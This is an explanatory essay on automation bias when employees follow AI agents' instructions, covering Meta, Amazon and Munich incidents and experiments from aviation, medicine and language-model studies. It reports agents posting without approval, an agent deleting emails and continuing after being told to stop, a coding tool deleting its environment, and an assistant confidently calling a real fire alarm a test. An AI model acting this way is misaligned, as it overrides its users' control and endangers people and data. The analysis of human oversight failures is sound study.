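# Automation bias when employees act on instructions written by AI agents

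## What happens when an employee follows an agent's instruction

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is doing something wrong because the system recommended it, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine, where pilots and doctors use systems that raise alerts and recommend actions.

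Offices now use AI agents, which are software built on a language model (a program that produces text) that carries out several steps on its own, such as searching documents, posting messages or changing files. Agents answer questions in company forums, chat channels and ticket queues, and employees act on the answers. An agent-written instruction is text in which an agent tells a person what to do, and which the person then carries out with their own access rights. The access rights matter most because an agent that can't change a database may be instructing an engineer who can.

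Few studies have tested agent-written instructions in a real workplace. The evidence comes mostly from a small number of incidents, the clearest of which happened at Meta in March 2026.

### The forum answer at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague, a software engineer, asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, compared the tool to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. The Verge added that only the engineer should have seen the answer, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

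An employee at Meta followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, which gave staff access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. The company confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

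The coverage is less clear about who made the change. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* attributes it to the employee who had asked the question. Futurism wrote of "another employee", which could mean the asker or a third person reading the thread. Meta's defence depends on which it was. A spokesperson told The Verge that the employee interacting with the agent was fully aware that it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. If that employee also made the change, they knew they were acting on advice written by software. For a third person, Meta's statement establishes only that the disclaimer was there to read.

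Suppose the stronger reading is right. The employee still knew only part of what there was to know about the source of the instruction, that is, who or what produced it, at whose request, and from which documents or data. The footer gave the "what". It did not tell the reader that the engineer who ran the agent had never approved the answer. On a work forum, a colleague's reply normally comes with some unspoken evidence in its favour, because somebody considered it good enough to post under their own name. The Verge made a related observation: a human could have posted the same bad advice, but might have tested it further and thought harder before sharing it. A reader could know that a bot had written the text and still assume that a colleague had looked it over. (Whether bot labels change what readers do at all is a separate empirical question.)

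The employee could also have checked the instruction's scope, meaning what it would change, whom it would affect, and whose permission it needed. A person can often judge scope without being able to judge correctness. The employee was asking for help or reading the thread for it, presumably because they did not know the answer, so it may be unreasonable to expect them to spot the technical error. It is more reasonable to expect them to notice that a step alters other people's access to data, though how noticeable that was depends on what the step looked like, which Meta did not describe in its statement.

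Meta's forum is an example of a shared workflow, in which several people and agents pass work through a common forum, chat channel, ticket queue or code repository. People in a shared workflow can easily lose track of who is responsible for checking. The person who asked the question had not chosen to consult an agent, and the engineer who consulted one had not decided to publish its answer. Each could assume that the other had checked the answer, or that there was nothing to check yet.

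Companies usually rely on a human in the loop to prevent this, meaning that a person must review, approve or carry out what an automated system proposes. In Meta's case, a person could have intervened at two points. The engineer could have reviewed the answer before it went up, but the agent posted it without approval. The employee who acted on it was then the only person left between the answer and the data. The arrangement failed even though this employee was in the loop and nothing would have happened unless they acted.

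The spokesperson emphasized this last step, saying that the agent had only replied to a question and that the breach would not have happened had the engineer who acted "known better" or made other checks. That is probably true but incomplete. Engadget reported that Meta's internal report named further issues behind the breach, without specifying them. At a minimum, Meta's access controls let the change go through, so either no one else had to approve it or whoever did missed the problem.

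### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's case came to light in the same month, during an argument about a separate issue. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers. The note cited a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

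Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so nobody outside the company can tell how much damage the advice did. It may have been the six-hour failure, though at the time Amazon attributed that to a faulty software deployment.

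The tool may not have been an agent. Amazon calls it "an AI tool" in its post, but Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes the post as saying "an agent". The distinction makes little difference to the engineer's position, because either way the software searched company documents, drew a conclusion and presented it as advice, and the engineer carried it out.

Unlike the error in Meta's case, this one began with an out-of-date wiki. The tool may have read the wiki accurately and still given wrong advice. An engineer who opens an old page might notice its age from the date of the last edit or the name of a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's answer can lose those signs because the tool rewrites the old content in confident present-tense prose. Amazon did not say whether the tool had linked to the page or shown its date. Either way, the missing check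 was on the documents the tool used.

Amazon also claimed that the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI". It blamed systems that let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. This seems to conflict with the admission about the wiki, but the two statements can both be true, because the advice explains why the engineer took the step, while the permissive systems explain why it did so much harm. In the terms used above, the incident involved both a source problem and a scope problem, and Amazon called the scope problem the cause.

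The press and Amazon also disagree about what happened next. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported this as fact and added that Amazon had always had ordinary code review, but a separate approval for AI output would be new. Amazon told Fortune that no such sign-off applied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and said in its own post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

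Later details suggest that Amazon's denial was narrower than it sounds. Roytburg relayed that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. He also relayed a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important systems, in which engineers had to obtain two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Such a rule applies to every change to those systems, whether or not engineers use AI, so Amazon could adopt it and still truthfully deny that it had introduced approvals for people who use AI tools. Most likely, review did get stricter for critical systems, and the AI-specific sign-off either never went beyond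 the briefing note or was dropped because of the publicity. The published evidence does not show which.

A rule about AI-assisted changes catches code written by an AI tool, because that code usually comes through the tool. It would catch the wiki incident only if the engineer volunteered that the idea had come from an AI tool, because once a person has read the advice and typed the commands, the change looks like any other human change. A rule that applies to the system doesn't depend on the engineer disclosing where the idea came from.

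### The fire alarm

The third case is much smaller and relies on one person's account. In February 2026 a user posting as tagir_valeev described a fire alarm in an office in Munich. A colleague had written "Fire alarm in the office building" in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, hoping somebody knew more. Glean, an AI assistant the company had connected to Slack, replied to her privately that the siren was just a scheduled test and that she did not need to leave her workplace. The alarm was real, and the post included a picture of the fire brigade near the building.

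Nothing in the post suggests that she or anyone else stayed inside because of the answer, but the case is useful as an example of how an assistant words an instruction. The reply went on to give an emergency number and to suggest asking at reception if she was unsure or if something seemed off, such as smoke or people evacuating. The assistant offered this way to check only for a reader who already had doubts, directly after a sentence that gave her a reason not to have any. Checking would have taken only a phone call or a short walk, and the siren itself was evidence against the advice.

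The reply gave no sign of its source, so the reader could not tell whether the assistant had found a notice about that day's siren, a notice about another day's, or a general page about drills. The question in Munich was of general interest, but the reply was private, so colleagues in the channel who might have known better could not see or correct it. At Meta, by contrast, the trouble was partly that an answer meant for one person became visible to many.

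### Agents that advise and agents that act

News coverage tended to group the Meta incident with cases in which an agent did the damage itself. Futurism and The Decoder both discussed it alongside the experience of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta and who reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails and carried on after she told it to stop. Coverage also often compared it to an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm, allowed Kiro to make certain changes in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a cost calculator that customers use went down for 13 hours. Meta had an incident of this sort in August 2026. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), a machine-written summary in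 the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes a Meta model that reached another company's computer system during a security test because a configuration error had given it internet access.

In these cases no person carried out the harmful step, so the remedies are to take permissions away from the agent, separate it from important systems, and require approval before it changes anything. Amazon blamed the Kiro incident on misconfigured access controls and afterwards required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on.

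Limiting an agent's permissions protects much less when the agent only gives advice. The Meta agent changed no access settings, and the decisive access rights in that breach belonged to a human. The AI tool at Amazon could misread the state of a system from an old wiki without having the right to change anything. Nik Kairinos, who heads a company that sells AI safety software, told ITPro that the Meta agent needed no privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". He has a product to sell, but his description is accurate. In an August 2025 survey by the identity-management company Okta, cited by ITPro, however, 78% of security leaders named access and permissions for "non-human identities" as their main security concern.

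The same agent can advise at one step and act at another, though. Meta's agent acted when it posted to the forum, which the engineer had not approved. If Meta had not allowed the agent to post, the engineer would have received the answer privately and might have read it before deciding whether to share it. In that case, the permission control would have protected the data indirectly, by keeping one reviewer in place. The same control would not have helped at Amazon, where, by the company's account, the engineer got the advice and then acted on it.

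When an agent can take actions itself, someone has to design the step where a person approves them, and decide what that reviewer will see and when. An agent that only advises needs no such step, because its advice has no effect until an employee carries it out. The employee's involvement is not a reliable safeguard, since nobody has decided what they should check, given them time to check it, or told them that they are the last person who can.

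### Whether these were cases of automation bias

Neither Meta nor Amazon has published a full incident report. The only public information is a few sentences from each company and some journalism based on internal documents. Calling the two incidents automation bias is therefore an inference from the outcome. In both, a person followed wrong advice and a check would have helped, but several other causes would also produce that pattern.

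One possible explanation is lack of knowledge, as Meta's phrase "known better" suggests. Someone who cannot evaluate an answer has no evidence of their own that the machine's output could override. They might have followed the same advice from a textbook or a stranger.

Time pressure is another possible explanation, and there is some reason to take it seriously at Amazon. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day after job cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that measures office activity. In that analysis, time on email and chat more than doubled after workers adopted AI tools, and time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the engineer with the wiki was short of time, but it does describe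 conditions under which people skip checks on advice from anyone.

Ordinary trust in a colleague's post may also explain why the employee followed the instruction. The answer at Meta appeared in a thread where the asker was waiting for help from coworkers, after a coworker had taken up the question. Employees often act on forum answers without verifying them, mostly with good results, and an organisation in which nobody did so would get very little done. If the employee would have followed the same answer from a human engineer just as quickly, the agent introduced the error, but automation bias does not explain why the employee trusted it.

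Complacency is even harder to establish. It means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after the system has been reliable. Establishing it would require knowing how often the Meta agent or the Amazon tool had been right before, and how closely the employees had checked its earlier answers. The companies' statements don't include this information.

Ordinary records would separate these explanations. They include the time between the post and the change, whether the employee opened any other document in that time, whether anyone in the thread disagreed, and how the same employee treated answers from human colleagues. What the company should do depends on which explanation is right. If the employee lacked the knowledge to check the instruction, a prompt to think twice will not help much, but a second reviewer who has that knowledge might. If the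 employee was short of time, the remedy is fewer urgent tasks or a slower route to critical systems. If the employee trusted the post because a colleague seemed to endorse it, the remedy is to show plainly that no colleague did. The term "automation bias" fits only if the employee had the means and time to check but relied on the agent's answer instead.

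## How often people follow wrong machine advice

Unlike the public record of the Meta and Amazon incidents, experiments can show whether people relied on advice they could have checked, because the researchers decide which advice is wrong and know what evidence each participant had. Most of the experiments used flight simulators or medical cases, and some recent ones used language models. The reported rates of following wrong advice range from about 7% to 100%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

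### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the panel could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

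Each student faced 100 events. In six of them the aid displayed nothing, and missing one of these events counted as an omission error. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). In another six events the aid gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and following it counted as a commission error. Students did so 3.92 times on average (65%). Only one student made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

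On average, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's directions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They followed two-thirds of its wrong directions even though they believed it was wrong almost one time in five. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

Professional pilots have more reason than students in a laboratory to care about a missed gauge, but they also followed a false warning. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually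 all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Ignoring a real fire might be worse than losing a healthy engine, but the pilots did not think this justified a shutdown based on the message alone. They had the knowledge and the evidence to check the message, and they had acted against a rule they agreed with. This is much closer to the strict meaning of automation bias than anything on record about Meta or Amazon.

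Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, adds that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators of the fire that they "remembered" but that had not been present. A company investigating an incident should therefore be careful with even an employee's honest recollection of what they checked, and prefer logs where it has them.

The engine-fire trial had no group of pilots without the warning display. Aviation Today reports a separate study that made a similar comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically.

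### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. The aid gave correct directions for 88 events, and its users gained about 11 correct responses on those, which outweighed their losses on the other 12. A manager who saw only the total would correctly conclude that the aid worked, but might never learn that its users followed most of its wrong directions.

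Measuring over-reliance requires both the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose an agent gives two employees 100 instructions each, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Suppose also that an employee who rejects a wrong instruction then does the right thing, and that an employee who rejects a right one then does something wrong.

| | Employee A | Employee B |
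|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions followed | 10 of 10 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Right instructions rejected | 0 of 90 (0%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |
| Correct outcomes | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Employee A checks nothing and Employee B catches most of the errors, yet both are correct 90% of the time. If the agent improved to 98 right instructions out of 100, A's accuracy would rise to 98% with no change in A's behavior. A's mistakes could also be more serious. A wrong instruction that A follows could expose a database, while the usual result of B wrongly rejecting an instruction may be a delay while B asks somebody else.

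Researchers also divide by different totals, which explains some of the low figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. The researchers recorded whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. Wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%).

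The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Counted the same way, Skitka's students made commission errors in only about 4% of events. Even so, the advice in the pathology study corrected 29 wrong judgements but overturned 38 correct ones. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but they were not similarly better at accepting right advice. They could therefore have been more reluctant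 to change their minds in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

The design probably encouraged that reluctance, because participants, like the pathology experts, had already committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Employees who ask a question on a company forum often have not settled on an answer, so they may follow wrong advice more often than the participants in these two studies did.

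### Following a robot out of a building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing whether people obey a machine's instruction in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room. It performed badly on the way for half of them. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the robot entering the wrong room and circling twice before it reached the right one.

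While each participant completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just watched it go wrong.

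The figure of 26 leaves out two people who never left the room and two whom the researchers removed from the study, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). If the two who stayed count as not following the robot, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93%.

In one of Robinette and colleagues' smaller exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. In earlier simulation-based research without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have led participants to see the robot as an authority figure.

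It is hard to know how much it mattered to participants that the robot was a machine. Some told the researchers that they followed it because of its sign, and they might have followed a stranger in a high-visibility vest just as readily. As volunteers in a university study, participants may also have suspected that the smoke was part of the experiment and followed the robot simply to cooperate.

The robot's sign is relevant to offices, though, because an agent that posts as "Database Support" carries a similar label, which readers may take as evidence of expertise in the company's databases. The Munich assistant that described a real fire alarm as a scheduled test was in a similar position to the robot, although nobody appears to have obeyed it.

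### Doctors with decision software

The best-known pooled estimate comes from medicine. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support systems, which suggest diagnoses or treatments, increased the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no system. The increase is relative, so if doctors working alone would make 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25. Because the estimate measures only the added errors, it leaves out cases in which a doctor followed wrong advice but would have been wrong anyway.

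Individual experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for signs of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

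These falls may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with correct suggestions. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so the radiologists might have scored below 80% on their own. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced specialists working in their own field gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

A study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, found a lower rate in a setting where patients were treated based on the reading. According to the summary in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment. The result is especially useful for thinking about workplaces because the clinicians were qualified and responsible for what happened next, yet still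 accepted a large share of the errors.

### Advice from language models

Most of the older systems displayed an alert, a category or a short direction, whereas a language model can explain its answer in several paragraphs. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

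*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

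About 70% of the physicians studied chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received recommendations with errors added. On the main score, which also graded the physicians' reasoning, the first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

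These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point overall difference in leading diagnoses reflects a difference of about 29 points on the altered cases. Both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so we can't tell from the trial how the physicians would have done without them. Training and voluntary use did not prevent the harm.

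GPT-4o is an old model by now, but its age probably matters less than it would in most studies, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but that wouldn't show whether physicians notice the ones that remain. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1, but it gave both groups the same errors to test a remedy.

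*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants from a more general population. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could chat with an AI assistant, which gave correct answers on some trials and wrong ones on others. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

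In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on more than half of the trials. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that when they did, they followed over 90% of the correct advice and about 80% of the incorrect advice. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

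The small gap between 90% for correct advice and 80% for wrong advice is the most worrying part of this result, because it suggests that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, or didn't try. But the harm is smaller than the 80% figure suggests. People working without the assistant got only about 46% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy fell to about 31% with faulty advice, a loss of 15 points, and rose to 71% with correct advice.

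Access to the assistant also made participants more confident, even when its answer was wrong. An employee who is unsure about an instruction may ask a colleague before acting on it, but has less reason to ask if the agent's answer removes the doubt.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Accepting a quick answer to a low-stakes puzzle can be a sensible way to save effort. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that participants moved less strongly towards a language model's guess when the guess was wrong, and that some reached the right answer by questioning the model until it contradicted itself. But it found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Unlike someone in a private chat, a person reading a finished forum post can question the agent this way only if it answers replies and they think to ask.

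### Applying the results to an employee who reads an agent's post

The main reason to expect lower rates at work is that employees have something to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that explain their output. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own fields. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts on realistic tasks.

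The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways. Most of the studies that found automation bias had participants make predictions, which are harder to check. The radiologists and airline pilots were experts doing familiar work, yet they often followed wrong advice. Expertise and realistic tasks therefore seem to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

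It is also unclear whether the employee counts as an expert, since even a skilled engineer who asks a forum for help is usually working on a system they don't know well. They may then be more like the Mechanical Turk worker than the radiologist, except that a mistake could damage a system they are responsible for. The electrocardiogram study is a better guide to the effect of responsibility, but its clinicians were qualified to read the charts themselves.

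Checking is also harder in an office than it was in the simulator. Skitka's students could check the wrong directions by glancing at reliable gauges on the same screen. An employee may have to find the current documentation, inspect the live system or wait for a reply from the team that owns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Data labelling is ordinary paid desk work, so the experiment may be closer to office conditions than a simulated cockpit is. The result suggests that employees will follow more wrong instructions when checking takes longer.

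The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It gives no single rate, and one would be misleading because the experiments differ so much.

Most participants also worked alone, whereas in a forum somebody who knows the system might object before anyone acts. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, give some reason to doubt that visible disagreement is enough to stop people from following a machine. In their simulated emergency, a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions, and agents' posts usually contain explanations. However, colleagues can answer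 questions and explain why the advice is wrong, which the animated crowd could not do.

Few experiments measure what employees do with advice at work. *Check the box!*, a study of AI systems that help shortlist job applicants, found the same gap in personnel selection, where earlier studies had surveyed human resources staff about their views of such systems but had not shown how the staff used them. The missing experiment on agent-written instructions would place right and wrong answers in a working forum and record which ones employees carry out.

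Until someone runs it, a company can estimate how much the uncertainty matters. The expected number of wrong instructions that employees carry out is the total number of instructions, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of those that employees follow. Suppose that agents give 1,000 instructions a month and 5% are wrong. If employees follow a quarter of the 50 wrong ones, as the clinicians did with the electrocardiograms, they will carry out about 12 a month. If they follow 65%, as the students in the simulator did, they will carry out about 32. A company could probably tolerate either number for instructions about spreadsheet formulas, but not for instructions that change who can read customer data.

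## How checking declines when the agent is usually right

These monthly estimates assume that employees keep following the same share of wrong instructions, but that share probably rises over time. An employee who has just started using an agent may check many of its answers, find nothing wrong, and check fewer the next month. Some of this decline is a reasonable way to save time, but it can turn into complacency.

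After a run of correct outputs, people expect fewer errors and turn their attention to other work, then miss a failure they could have caught. The evidence for each stage comes mostly from separate psychology experiments.

### A run of correct outputs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer over four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

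After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. Some participants in the constant group had a consistently poor routine, so steady performance may reduce checking even when that performance is poor.

An office agent looks much like the constant routine to the person reading its answers. Its tone and format stay the same even when an answer relies on an outdated wiki page, as the advice at Amazon did. But the participants in the simulator monitored continuously, while an employee may ask an agent three questions a day. The experiment doesn't show whether checking recovers overnight.

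A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of an agent's instructions are wrong, about 36% of employees (0.95²⁰) would still see no errors in their first 20. As a rule of thumb, after *n* instructions with no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 15% after 20 instructions and 6% after 50.

Even this calculation assumes that the employee would have noticed an error. Some errors in an agent's work are silent defects, meaning that the available checks do not reveal them. If a permission change solved the employee's problem but also exposed customer data, the employee would remember it as a success, at least until somebody discovered the exposure.

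### Why people miss rare errors

Radiologists and airport screeners also look for things that are rarely there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Psychologists imitate such work by asking people to find a target among similar-looking objects and varying how often the target appears. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

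*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher, when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists, although rarity is only one reason a radiologist might miss a tumour.

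Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of the extra misses. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, written *c*, measures how much evidence they require before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that a change in the criterion causes most of the extra misses. People can still tell targets from everything else about as well as before, but they want stronger evidence before they say something is wrong.

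This can be a sensible adjustment. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 agent outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and rejects any that look suspicious enough to pass a threshold. Suspiciousness follows a normal curve for both right and wrong outputs, and the wrong ones score two standard deviations higher on average (*d′* = 2). If half of the outputs were wrong, the reviewer would make the fewest mistakes with a threshold midway between the two averages. With only 10% wrong, the threshold that minimizes mistakes is about 1.1 standard deviations higher (ln(0.9/0.1)/*d′*).

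| Reviewer's threshold | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs questioned | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 16 of 100 | 143 of 900 | 159 |
| Raised because errors are rare | 54 of 100 | 16 of 900 | 70 |

Raising the threshold more than halves the reviewer's total mistakes but more than triples the number of the agent's errors they miss. This is worthwhile only if missing a wrong output does no more harm than questioning a right one. When an instruction changes who can read customer data, missing an error does much more harm.

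People may also stop looking sooner. A leading account of the effect adds a quitting threshold, which is how long someone searches before deciding there is nothing to find. Someone who has opened the documentation 30 times without finding a problem may close it sooner the next time.

Feedback seems to matter a great deal, although experiments have had mixed results on whether the effect disappears without it. Among the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, one on road hazards found the effect only when the researchers told participants whether their answers were right. Another found the same pattern when novices and experts looked for blast cells, which are immature blood cells. This is probably because people learn how rare the targets are when they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Employees learn a similar lesson whenever an instruction appears to work. They often don't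 get the feedback that might correct them, because an instruction with a silent defect also appears to work.

A better agent may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its users go from missing 30% of the errors to missing 40%. Out of 1,000 instructions, undetected errors fall from 30 to 20. The company is better off, but its undetected errors have fallen by only a third, while the agent's error rate has fallen by half.

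The direction of this effect is more likely than the percentages to carry over to offices. Finding a shape in a picture takes eyesight and patience, but finding an error in an instruction also takes knowledge of the system. An employee without that knowledge will miss common errors as well as rare ones.

### Where the attention goes

Lower expectations alone cannot explain the decline in the simulator, which occurred only when participants had other tasks besides monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, they had the same opportunity to learn what to expect from the routine, yet they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

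Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, therefore put attention at the centre of their account. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide attention between an automated task and everything else. In their review, both problems occur in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure complacency. (Whether training can prevent automation bias, which they deny, is a separate question about remedies.)

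The account fits Skitka's students, who were also doing the joystick task. It also fits ordinary work, where an employee who asks an agent for a database command is usually trying to finish something else, and checking the command takes time away from that.

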